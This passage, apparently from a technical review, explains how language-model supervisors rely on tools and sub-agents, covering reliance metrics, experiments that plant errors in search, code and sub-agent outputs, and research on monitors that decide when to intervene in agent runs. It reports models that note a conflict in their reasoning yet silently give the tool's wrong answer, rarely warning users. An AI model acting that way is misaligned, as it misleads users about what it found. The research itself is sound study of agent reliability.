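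The table assumes that the supervisor keeps the answer when both sources are right, and never finds the right answer when both are wrong. Real models sometimes break both assumptions. In a fault-diagnosis test in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), the final answer was wrong in 9 of the 580 cases where both sources were right, and right in 3 of the 76 where both were wrong.

The supervisor scores 13.5 points higher with the specialist than alone, because it gains 150 corrections and loses 15 right answers. But the combined system scores 4.5 points lower than the specialist alone, because the supervisor repairs 75 of the specialist's errors and rejects 120 of its corrections. A supervisor improves on its specialist only if the errors it repairs outnumber the corrections it rejects. With 75 repairs, this one would have had to accept more than 195 of the 270 corrections.

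Some researchers have combined the two rates into one number, using their sum or ratio. The sum is useful because it comes to about 100 percent whenever a supervisor defers at random. For example, a supervisor that follows the specialist in a random 40 percent of disagreements will accept about 40 percent of the corrections and keep about 60 percent of its own right answers. A sum above 100 percent, such as the 139 percent here, is evidence that the supervisor can tell right from wrong to some degree.

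But the sum gives the two rates equal weight, although in this table one point of relative AI reliance covers three times as many cases as one point of relative self-reliance. If the two rates were swapped, so that the supervisor accepted 225 of the 270 corrections and kept 50 of its 90 right answers, the sum would be unchanged, but accuracy would rise to 83.5 percent, slightly above the specialist's.

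We can also divide the shortfall from the oracle by cause. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following a source too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Its ideal decision-maker knows how likely each source is to be right on each case. For simplicity, assume it knows for certain which sources are right, which makes it the selector oracle. In the 360 cases where exactly one source was right, the supervisor followed the specialist 165 times. If it had followed the specialist equally often, but only when the specialist was right, it would have been correct in 560 + 165 + 90 = 815 cases. These are the 560 where both sources were right, the 165 where it followed the specialist, and the 90 where only the supervisor's own answer was right. The supervisor therefore lost 30 cases by following the specialist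 on the wrong cases, and the other 105 by following it too seldom.

The gap to the oracle, 13.5 points here, is the most that better selection could add, not an estimate of what a real supervisor could gain. Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions by flipping separate coins. Each is right half the time, and at least one is right on 75 percent of the questions, so the gap to the oracle is 25 points. Yet no supervisor choosing between them could expect to do better than 50 percent. Trying to close the gap is worthwhile only if something in the case, the answers or the sources' records indicates which source to follow.

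### Measures for planted errors

A good specialist may make too few mistakes for a test, so researchers often plant some. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned and counted how often the altered content reached the final answer. The *adoption rate* is that count divided by the number of cases in which a tool returned the planted error. If a tool returns planted wrong totals for 200 orders and the purchasing assistant copies 80 of them into its final answers, its adoption rate is 40 percent.

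A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a supervisor trusts its tools too much, because it may have no answer of its own. The assistant can't know today's exchange rate, for example, so it has to accept the one it gets. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the *displacement rate*, which is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three independent attempts. (They call this the "override rate", because the tool's output overrides the model's answer.) If the assistant could have totaled 120 of the 200 orders correctly on its own but copied the planted figure in 30 of those, its displacement rate is 25 percent.

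A supervisor may be acting reasonably even when it gives up a right answer for a tool's wrong one. If it is 70 percent confident in its own answer and the tool is right 95 percent of the time, it should normally accept the tool's answer when the two differ. If a tester then makes every tool output wrong, this sensible policy produces a high displacement rate. The rate is better evidence of misplaced trust if the supervisor had reason to be sure of its own answer, or if the planted error is obviously absurd, like the calculator's 9,120.

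The rates also depend heavily on how absurd the error is. In web searches, average adoption was 68.0 percent for plausible wrong answers and 12.6 percent for unrelated ones, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both received the same errors. Both rates count only the planted content, so if an assistant rejects a planted total of 9,120 but reports 921, which is also wrong, neither rate includes that mistake.

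Neither rate counts missed corrections, because the tool is never right in these tests. A supervisor that ignored every tool would score a perfect zero on both. *MemToC* (2026) avoids this by testing models with both right and wrong tool results. It asks each model 542 factual questions without tools, repeats them with these results, and sorts the responses into the same four groups as the table of 1,000 cases.

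### What to compare the supervisor with

None of these figures means much without the supervisor's unaided answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who record an unaided answer first may anchor on it when they give their second. With a language model, a tester can avoid this by getting the unaided answer in a separate call and leaving it out of the next one. The precaution seems worthwhile, since the models Kim tested missed more corrections when he put their earlier diagnosis back into the prompt. The unaided answer can also change with the wording of the question, so *MemToC* collects it again for each wording.

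Language models also change their answers for no apparent reason. Kim sent every case twice with an identical prompt, and a third time with the specialist's diagnosis added. To find how much harm wrong advice does, he takes the cases that the model first got right and computes

share wrong after the advice − share wrong on the plain repeat

Suppose that in the table of 1,000 cases, asking the supervisor again without the specialist's diagnosis would have turned 6 of its 90 right answers into wrong ones. The specialist's wrong diagnoses turned 15, so they account for a net 9, or 10 percent of the 90 instead of about 17. The accepted corrections need the same adjustment, because the supervisor would have corrected some of its 270 wrong answers on a second attempt without help.

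A test with planted errors also needs a matching condition with correct outputs. Otherwise, a supervisor that distrusts everything would seem good at spotting errors. Yang and colleagues included such a condition, measuring accuracy on the same kinds of task with unaltered results.

The final comparison is between the combination and the stronger source alone. For the 1,000 cases, reporting only that the specialist raised the supervisor's accuracy from 65 to 78.5 percent would be true but misleading, because the specialist alone reached 83. For each model, Kim subtracts the better of the two separate accuracies from the combined accuracy. The same calculation gives −4.5 points here. Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only when the combination beats both of its members. A company may still have reasons to keep a supervisor that fails this test, for instance if the specialist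 can't write the maintenance order, but then it should probably tell the supervisor to copy the specialist's diagnosis.

Estimating these rates takes more cases than one might expect. The 83 percent for relative self-reliance comes from only 90 of the 1,000 cases, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. Kim's main test had 150 cases, of which 12 to 15 per model counted toward that rate.

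### Predicting failure and deciding to intervene

While a specialist works, the supervisor has to decide whether to interrupt. Interrupting is worthwhile only if it leads to a better outcome than letting the specialist continue, so a high estimated risk that the specialist will fail is not enough reason to step in.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to watch AI agents and predict failure. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 percentage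 points.

Their explanation compares the same tasks with and without intervention. Let p be the share that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervening helps only if p > d / (r + d). The rescued and ruined tasks correspond to accepted corrections and harmful acceptances, except that here the agent beneath is the one that receives the advice. In a simulation of household chores, a pilot with 50 tasks gave r = 12 percent and d = 56 percent, so the agent had to fail more than 82 percent of the time for intervention to pay. It failed about 89 percent of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks the warnings raised success by 2.8 points. Better prediction would have added little on the question set. Intervening only in runs that were certain to fail would have gained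 4 to 8 points, because the agents often couldn't make use of the interruption.

These are averages over many tasks, and a supervisor has to decide about one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the quantity it needs. Let h be the state of a run so far, and let Q(h) for each possible action be the average result of taking that action at h, with costs subtracted. The *intervention value* is the Q of intervening, and its *advantage* is

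Q of intervening at h − Q of continuing at h

An agent's probability of failure helps estimate the value of letting it continue, but not the value of handing the task to a stronger agent. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, while a handoff subtracts 0.05 and each further step subtracts 0.01. Two runs are both certain to fail after five more steps, so continuing is worth −1.05 in each. In the first, the stronger agent can finish the job in six steps, so a handoff is worth 0.89. In the second, the agent has already destroyed something the task requires. The stronger agent would also fail after six steps, which makes a handoff worth −1.11, so it is best to quit. A rule based only on the risk of failure would treat both runs the same way, even though only the first should be handed off.

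Ordinary records aren't enough to calculate the advantage, because they contain the result of only one action. Zhang and colleagues instead used simulations, in which they could replay a run to a chosen point and try each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner, and quitting. They then trained simple programs to choose among the three using information available at that point, such as the number of steps taken and the agent's stated confidence. They scored each program by its *regret*, which is how much worse its chosen option did than the best option, on average.

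In the household simulation, the rule based on failure risk had a regret of 0.506, and a program trained on the results of all the options had a regret of 0.110. Because these two differed in several ways, Zhang and colleagues also compared two programs with the same inputs, learning method and kind of decision rule. The one trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, and the one trained to predict the intervention value had a regret of 0.094. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, a handoff was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent.

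Calibrating the risk scores doesn't help with this. Calibration changes the numbers but normally keeps their order, so thresholds can pick out exactly the same groups of runs as before. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's confidence scores, the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

A live test of the method used 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. The rule based on failure risk handed off 48 percent of the tasks and had a 37 percent success rate. The program trained on intervention results handed off 35 percent and had a 45 percent success rate. Handing off every task at the start had a 40 percent success rate.

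The advantage in live runs is real but modest. Under the study's scoring, the better program averaged 0.020 per task, while quitting every task at the first opportunity would have averaged −0.010. The benefit also depends on having a useful intervention. On two sets of reasoning questions, where intervening meant asking the same model to answer again, regret fell by only 0.029 and 0.019, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The supervised agents were small models, far behind today's best.

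Trying every option from the same point roughly doubled the work of collecting the data, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra trials produced 92 percent of the gain. Rewinding to that point is the harder requirement, because nobody can return a pumping station to the moment before a shutdown to see whether the bearing would have held. Its operators could compare similar alarms with and without a shutdown to learn whether shutdowns help on average, but they still wouldn't know which shutdowns had helped.

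## Experiments that plant errors in tool and sub-agent outputs

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, June 2024) tested language models with a broken calculator like the purchasing assistant's. Five models got 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with the output of a calculator rigged to change one digit, add or drop digits, or flip the sign. GPT-3.5 solved 85 percent of the problems without a calculator, 99 percent with a working one and 23 percent with the broken one. Stronger models of the time lost less. GPT-4 fell from 90 percent without a calculator to 76 percent with the broken one, and Gemini 1.5 fell from 90 to 84. The models that went wrong tended to copy the false number and make up working to justify it. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only whether the calculator's output was correct, their rejections depended more on how many characters were wrong than on how far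 off the number was.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) planted errors in retrieved text. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, each with a passage containing the answer, and then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o gave the passage's wrong answer 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. When only the passage was right, both followed it 90 percent of the time. Models adopted an error less often if it was extreme or if they had been confident in their own answer. For example, the original passage gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, as 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 on its own, accepted 45 from one altered passage, and went back to 20 when another gave 300. The share of its own right answers that a model kept plus the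 share of right passages it followed comes to 149 percent for Claude Opus, 123 for GPT-4o and 100 for Llama 3, which is about what a model would score by choosing at random.

### Fourteen models and three tools

In both these studies, the researchers put the false output straight into the prompt. Yang and colleagues instead let 14 models call the tools themselves and altered what the tools returned.

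The web search experiment used 418 factual questions with answers current in April 2026. The models wrote their own search queries, and another language model rewrote the results so that the relevant ones all gave the same false answer. The researchers tested three types of false answer to each question, one at a time: plausible, unrelated and invented. For the name of Germany's chancellor, these were Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "11", the right answer to a different question; and "Teslan Fengrave".

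In the sub-agent test, the supervisor had to summarize three documents, either research papers or nineteenth-century novels. It had only the titles, but it could send a sub-agent to read each document and report back in five sentences. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each report with a false one. In the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, they changed the description of the design so that it used convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. In a milder variant, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

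For code, the models wrote short Python programs to solve 300 problems that each required one operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A cruder version used factors from about 2 to 101.

The table shows averages over the 14 models. The displacement rate covers only items that a model answered correctly without the tool.

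| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Displacement by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger factor) |

None of the models resisted errors from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 5 percent of the false code results, but 68 percent of the plausible search errors and 50 percent of the false claims in the sub-agent's summaries. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93 percent of the arithmetic problems on its own, but abandoned about half of those correct answers when the tool returned a false number. Reasoning at length before answering helped somewhat. In the larger of two Qwen3 models, it lowered the adoption of errors from 76 to 58 percent in search and from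 38 to 19 percent in code, but only from 39 to 36 percent with the sub-agent.

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger ones: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These adopted 49 to 59 percent of the plausible errors and had displacement rates of 33 to 40 percent. They did better than the average of the 14, but Gemini-3.7-flash, one of the 14, had a displacement rate of only 21 percent on the full set. With so few questions, the margins of error on the four displacement rates are 11 to 20 points, too wide to rank the models. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and nobody ran the four on the sub-agent or code tests.

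### Longer tasks

One could suspect that models are careless only on short, artificial questions. Yang and colleagues therefore planted errors in four longer tasks.

The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long texts. A sub-agent read the text and wrote a report of eight to ten sentences, and the researchers changed one decisive sentence so that it supported a wrong option. Seven models adopted the planted option in 94.7 percent of cases, and the displacement rate was 91.9 percent. With unaltered reports, the models answered correctly 99.2 percent of the time.

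These figures show how much a single false sentence from a sub-agent can change a supervisor's answers, but they are weak evidence that the supervisor judged badly. It could not see the text and had no other way to detect the error. Without a report, it answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Random guessing would get a question right in at least two of three attempts about 16 percent of the time, so some of the correct answers that the reports displaced were probably lucky guesses.

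On questions that require linking two to four facts found by web search, three models adopted 59 percent of the planted errors, with a displacement rate of 47 percent. On arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, seven models adopted 22 percent of the false code results, with a displacement rate of 21 percent. Adoption was lower in the word problems than in the single-operation test, even though the researchers kept the sign correct in the word problems, which made the errors harder to spot.

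Some tasks combined two tools. The supervisor had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number with a table it was given, and then calculate with that number. Six models got more than 98 percent of these tasks right when both tools worked. When both returned errors, accuracy fell to 26 percent if the fact came from a sub-agent and 20 percent if it came from a search. The models adopted each planted error about half the time, and either error was enough to make the answer wrong. If adopting one error were independent of adopting the other, the models would avoid both on about 23 and 18 percent of the tasks, close to the observed accuracies.

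### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models also received the planted errors in two other ways, as information from the user or as background text in the prompt. This made little difference for search results and summaries, except that adoption of false search answers rose from 75 to 83 percent when they came as background text. It mattered much more for arithmetic, where the models adopted 40.2 percent of the false results from the code tool, 3.8 percent of those in background text and 1.8 percent of those from the user.

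So the models were able to reject most of the false numbers. One explanation is that they do the sum themselves when a user mentions a result, but use a tool's result without checking it. A model can't recompute a chancellor's name this way, which would explain why the source mattered so little in search.

But the two conditions differ in more than the source of the number. In the tool condition, the model had just written a program to get the result and had been told to "use the tool to solve the problem". Without a tool, it was told to "solve the problem yourself". A model that follows the first instruction will report the number it is given more often than one that follows the second, even if both trust the number equally. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differ in tool access and in the structure of the exchange. The gap shows that an agent's handling of false numbers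 in a prompt is a poor predictor of its handling of false tool results, but it doesn't establish that trust in tools is the cause.

### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

Models often appear to detect a problem before they adopt an error. Nearly all of the 14 models made more tool calls when the code results were false than when they were right. Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that six models wrote before their final answers in runs where they adopted a plausible error. In the code test, the two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict or a suspicious result in 88 and 96 percent of these runs, and the correct value in 73 and 64 percent. In an invented example, a model calculates that 6.1 × 20 is 122, writes that the tool's 167 looks odd, and still answers 167.

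In search, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 50 and 59 percent of the adopting runs and the correct answer in 18 and 29 percent. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4 to 15 percent of runs across both tools. But OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a passing doubt. For the two Gemini models in the code test, only eight adopting runs had a readable summary. The label "conflict" also covers remarks about rounding or formatting. The Qwen figures for the correct value are therefore more informative.

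The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, recorded just after the first tool result arrived. Among results that the models went on to accept, the classifiers could tell false ones from correct ones almost perfectly. This shows that the internal activity contained information about the error, but the models may not have used it. The classifiers may also have detected only that some numbers looked odd, which would not show that the models represented the correct ones.

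Only 4.2 percent of the 25,659 final answers that adopted an error from search or code included a warning to the user that the tool's information might be wrong. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in 53 percent of the search answers where it adopted an error. Without that model, the rate is 1.5 percent.

### When the tool may be right

*MemToC* tests whether a model follows tools selectively, because its tool is sometimes right. The main results come from four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training).

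| Model | Keeps its right answer against a wrong result | Follows a right result when its own answer is wrong | Sum | Repeats a wrong result when its own answer is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 110.2 | 78.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 95.5 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 98.3 | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 96.9 | 78.4% |

Random choices again give a sum of about 100, or slightly less if a model sometimes gives an answer that matches neither source. By this measure, only the Llama model showed any real ability to tell right results from wrong ones, and that ability was slight. The other three followed the tool about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better, following 96 percent of the tool's right results, but it still kept only 21 percent of its own right answers when the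 tool contradicted them.

When the tool returned a message that the service was unavailable, the small models declined to answer in 74 to 99.5 percent of cases, but the larger model declined in only 44 percent. Reacting to an error message is therefore a separate skill from doubting a result that looks normal, and a developer who tests only the first learns little about the second.

These rates can also depend on how the instructions are worded and how the tool's result is presented. Rewording the instructions, with the same questions and tool results, caused a change of 7 to 15 percentage points in the share of right answers that a model kept. That is as large as most of the differences between the models, and Qwen2.5-7B ranked highest with one wording and lowest with another. When the tool's result was presented as a retrieved passage, Qwen repeated wrong results 35 points less often, but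 it also followed right results 25 points less often. The presentation made no detectable difference for three of the five models tested this way.

Two annotators read 120 answers in which models repeated a wrong tool result, and found none that told the user about a conflict. An earlier version of the test, with different questions and marking rules, had found 11 that did, out of 118.

### How much of this is misplaced trust?

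Some displacement is reasonable if the tool is normally reliable, as the search tool was. Six of the 14 models Yang and colleagues tested were right 94 percent of the time with unaltered search results, while all 14 averaged 55 percent without search. A model that is never more than 80 percent sure of its own answers would do well to follow search every time, which would give it a displacement rate of 100 percent in this test. By that standard, the average rate of 56 percent seems low.

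The displacement rate includes many answers that the model had little reason to be sure of. A model that gets a question right two times in three will still meet the requirement of at least two right answers in three attempts 74 percent of the time. Defending such an answer against a source that is right 94 percent of the time would be foolish. A stricter test would count only items that a model answers correctly in every one of many attempts.

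The design of the search test also made the false answers unusually persuasive. All the relevant results contained the same false answer and appeared to come from different websites, and searching again returned it too. On the real web, a page with an error will often appear alongside a correct one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer over its own correct one fell from 58 to 38 percent. Yang and colleagues' search figures are therefore probably higher than the rates for an error that appears on only one page.

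Disagreements that arise without planted errors give a rough idea of how often a supervisor should prefer the tool's answer. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer the same test questions once from memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1 percent of the questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2 percent of all questions, only the answer from memory on 2.7 percent, and neither on 4.2 percent. The tool-based answer was therefore right in nearly three quarters of the cases where exactly one answer was. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, only the answer from memory was right on 11.6 percent of questions and only the tool-based answer on 8.3 percent. For one small Llama model, the figures were 38.1 and 1.2 percent. A tool-based answer depends on how well the model uses the tool, and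 even a perfect calculator gives a wrong answer if the model enters the wrong sum. General trust in tools is therefore reasonable only for some supervisors.

The high reliability of tools explains a good part of the results. Models adopted false search answers 60 percent of the time for facts that never change and 77 percent of the time for facts that change fast, where a model's memory is most likely to be out of date. They adopted false claims in summaries 24 percent of the time for well-known papers and 55 percent of the time for papers published after their training data ended. It is even partly reasonable for models to defer more to code tools than to users, since Python almost never miscalculates and people often do. The small models in *MemToC* also had good reason to follow their tool. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, knew the answer to only about 30 percent of the questions, so it would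 gain from following any tool that is right more often than that. However, it could barely identify the questions on which it should have kept its own answer.

Other results don't fit. However reliable search is, a model should reject a result that names "11" as Germany's chancellor, because it can be practically certain that nobody has that name. Yet models adopted unrelated answers in 12.6 percent of cases, and in 6.6 percent of those where they had known the right answer. These averages may include more plausible errors. Yang and colleagues give "11" as an example of an unrelated answer but don't report that a model accepted it, and other unrelated answers may have been of the right type, such as one person's name in place of another's. They do report, however, that models adopted some answers of the wrong type. The invented answers also vary in plausibility. A model with old training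 data can't rule out a new chancellor called Teslan Fengrave, but it can rule out the year 54543 as the date of a past event.

The reversed signs are clearer evidence, because a supervisor can be sure of a sign without doing the calculation. The base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1, for example, must be positive because both numbers are greater than 1. Most models used the sign at least some of the time, and average adoption of false results fell from 56 percent when the sign was right to 15 percent when it was reversed. GPT-OSS-120B didn't use it on logarithms, even though every true answer was positive and about half of the false ones were negative. It adopted the false result in all 150 of its logarithm runs, including on every problem it had solved correctly on its own.

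A supervisor that doubted the code tool could easily have exposed the error by running a one-line program to print the number 1. Rerunning the original program would have reproduced the error, because the tool multiplied every number in its output by the same factor.

Reliability also doesn't explain which right answers the GPT models gave up in search. A model should give up fewer right answers about facts that never change than about facts that may have changed recently. Gemini-3.7-flash did so, giving up 17 percent of its right answers about unchanging facts and 34 percent of those about fast-changing ones. GPT-5.4-nano did the reverse, giving up 86 percent of its right answers about unchanging facts and 66 percent of those about fast-changing ones. All 14 models could name the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when the search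 results named him.

A model should also disclose when its own answer conflicts with a reliable tool's. Suppose a model calculates 122, the tool returns 167, and the model reasonably concludes that the tool is more likely to be right. It can answer 167 and add that its own calculation came to 122. The extra sentence takes almost no effort, and it gives the user a reason to check the figure before paying an invoice.

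## How a received answer shifts a model's own judgment

An adoption rate measures how often a model accepts a tool's answer over its own, but not how strongly the model favored its own answer or whether it could have caught the tool's error. Kawada and Kellis measured all three in more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The problems covered arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logic puzzles, physics, DNA sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics.

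One of the arithmetic problems is 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. Each model meets such a problem in three kinds of trial, always in a fresh conversation:

- It gets only the problem and has to produce an answer.
- It gets the problem and the number 137, and has to judge whether 137 is right.
- It gets the number from a tool or a user, and has to answer the original problem.

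If a model answers 137 in the third kind of trial, the other two kinds show whether it could have done the sum or caught the mistake. Kawada and Kellis also recorded the probability the model gave 137 before it saw any proposed answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so anyone running an open model can read off the probability of "Answer: 137".

### How much the first opinion counts

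The results roughly follow a simple law. Let q(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y before it receives the proposed answer v, and p(y) the probability afterward. Then

p(y) is proportional to q(y)^(1+a) × b(y)

where b(y) is a boost for the proposed answer v and equals 1 for every other answer. The exponent 1 + a is the *prior weight*, which sets how much of the first opinion survives. A Bayesian has a prior weight of 1, because it keeps its first opinion whole and multiplies in the new evidence. A model with a prior weight of 0 would forget its first opinion entirely.

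To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis showed each model several wrong values for the same problem and compared each value's odds against the truth before and after the model saw it. In the nine models they tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a 7-to-1 lead for the model's own answer shrinks to 7^0.4, or about 2.2 to 1, even before the boost.

In the earlier example with four possible answers, the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.70, and a specialist that is right 80 percent of the time returns B. If the specialist's errors are spread evenly, the correct boost for B is 12. The table compares a Bayesian with a model that applies the same boost but has a prior weight of 0.4.

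| Answer | Before | After, prior weight 1 | After, prior weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The Bayesian and the model with a weight of 0.4 both switch to B, which is correct here, though the model is too confident in B. The discount does more harm when the specialist is less accurate. If the specialist is right only 60 percent of the time, the correct boost is 4.5 and the Bayesian keeps A, but the model still switches. It would follow any specialist that is right more than about 42 percent of the time, even though its own first answer has a 70 percent chance of being right.

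In the arithmetic trials, the boosts typically multiplied the odds of the proposed value by 1,100 or more. Boosts this large may be warranted, because a source that is right 99 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers justifies multiplying the odds by 99,000.

The prior weight also depends on where the number comes from. In all nine models, it was lower for a tool's result (0.00 to 0.44) than for a user's message (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B had a weight of 0.00 for tool results, so its first opinion had no measurable effect on the outcome.

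Some of the difference between tools and users could come from the instructions that accompany a tool, as in the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues. But the wording of a user's message matters too. All nine models accepted wrong values more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when they wrote "I believe the answer is," with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. Both messages came from the user, so the mention of a calculator must have added authority, and anyone who can write into the conversation can add it the same way.

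Under the law, each new message discounts everything before it. With a prior weight of 0.4, the model's first opinion has a weight of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 after two messages, so a 7-to-1 lead shrinks to about 1.4 to 1 before counting the messages' boosts. The first message's boost is also discounted, so the later message counts for more, and two messages that agree have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. For a Bayesian with two independent sources, the order makes no difference. Kawada and Kellis found both effects on arithmetic problems, although seven of the nine models discounted less than the law predicted. A second message that was an exact copy of the first had little effect on most models, as it should.

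### Which wrong answers persuade

The law predicts that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the model already considered it plausible. This held in all nine models on arithmetic. On word problems, models most often accepted values close to the truth and least often accepted values ten times too small. This is not a flaw in itself, because a Bayesian is also easier to persuade of an answer it already considers plausible. A Bayesian's initial opinion even affects the outcome more than these models' opinions did.

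A source is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the model, because the model is more likely to accept them. To find each model's typical mistake on a problem, Kawada and Kellis had it answer 48 times and took the most common wrong answer. They then compared how often the model accepted that answer with how often it accepted other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B, the most resistant model, accepted its own typical mistakes 65 percent of the time and the other wrong answers 6 percent of the time. The two largest Llama models accepted 99 percent of their own mistakes and about 65 percent of the others. Qwen3-4B accepted nearly everything, so its gap was only 6 points.

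On most problems where a model had a typical mistake, it gave that mistake a higher probability than the correct answer before it saw any proposed answer. If a model tends to carry one ten too many in 4 × 28 + 15, it already leans toward 137, and a broken calculator that returns 137 seems to confirm it. In many of these cases, adopting the wrong answer doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model would have been wrong anyway. But a second opinion that could have exposed the mistake makes the model more certain of it. Tests that plant arbitrary errors can miss this problem.

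The third prediction is that the same evidence helps weak models and harms strong ones. Kawada and Kellis tested this mainly by comparing problems on which the same model was weak or strong. They used wrong values that were off by one, such as 128 for 127. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, seeing such a value raised its accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. On easier problems, it lowered accuracy from 76 to 22 percent in one case and from 100 to 41 percent in another.

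A wrong value can help because some of the boost to the proposed answer spreads to nearby answers, including the true one, so a model that would otherwise be guessing at least gets close. In eight of the nine models, these near misses helped when the model's own accuracy on the problem was below a single threshold and harmed when it was above. The threshold ranged from 16 to 47 percent, depending on the model.

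The reliability a source needs to be worth consulting therefore varies greatly within one model. The threshold ranged from below zero, where even a source that is always slightly wrong helps, to at least 95 percent. Always consulting a source can still be much better than never consulting it. When a source is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise off by one, and problems are spread evenly over the middle range of difficulty, always consulting it is up to 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best case-by-case policy, while never consulting it is 18 to 35 points less accurate.

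### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

The logic puzzles list up to 84 conditions on as many as 14 true-or-false variables. A proposed solution is much easier to check than to find. When the twelve models received values that broke at least one condition and then had to solve the puzzle, each gave those values as its answer in 93 to 100 percent of trials.

Kawada and Kellis also had the models check a sample of the same broken solutions, letting them work through the conditions. Eleven models rejected at least 90 percent of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 percent. Yet the models still used the solutions they had rejected, again in 93 to 100 percent of trials. Qwen3-32B used every broken solution when answering, although it rejected all of them when checking.

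This comparison exaggerates the gap. The models could write out their reasoning when checking, but when solving they had to give only the final values, with their reasoning mode switched off. When they had to check in a single word, ten of the twelve were no better than chance at telling valid solutions from broken ones. They also couldn't object when solving, because the instructions required a value for every variable, and a model that couldn't solve the puzzle had no better answer than the values it had received. The longer checks included only broken solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. On a separate test of single conditions, however, eleven models did better than chance, with 67 to 100 percent accuracy.

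The physics problems provide stronger evidence because the checks included right answers. In one type, objects at different temperatures come into contact, and the model has to calculate how much heat each absorbs. Qwen3-14B accepted 91 percent of the right answers and rejected nearly all the wrong ones, yet it still used 97.5 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest rate outside the logic puzzles, 99.4 percent on a DNA task, but that result is less informative because its checks were slightly worse than guessing. They accepted half of the right answers and rejected only 40 percent of the wrong ones.

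If the result of checking a value influenced the answer, models would use rejected values less often than other wrong values. In 34 of 42 model-task combinations in physics and DNA, the difference was under 1 percentage point. Rejecting a value clearly reduced its use in only one type of task, writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence in reverse order, which a model can check letter by letter.

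Giving models room to reason while solving the problem didn't help most of them, because they used little of it. They could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and on electrical circuits it adopted 93 percent of wrong answers when it had to respond immediately. With room to reason, it adopted 45 percent in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21 percent in the third where it wrote most. It corrected the answer in 317 trials and adopted the wrong one in 196. In 54 of those 196, its written work already contained every correct value.

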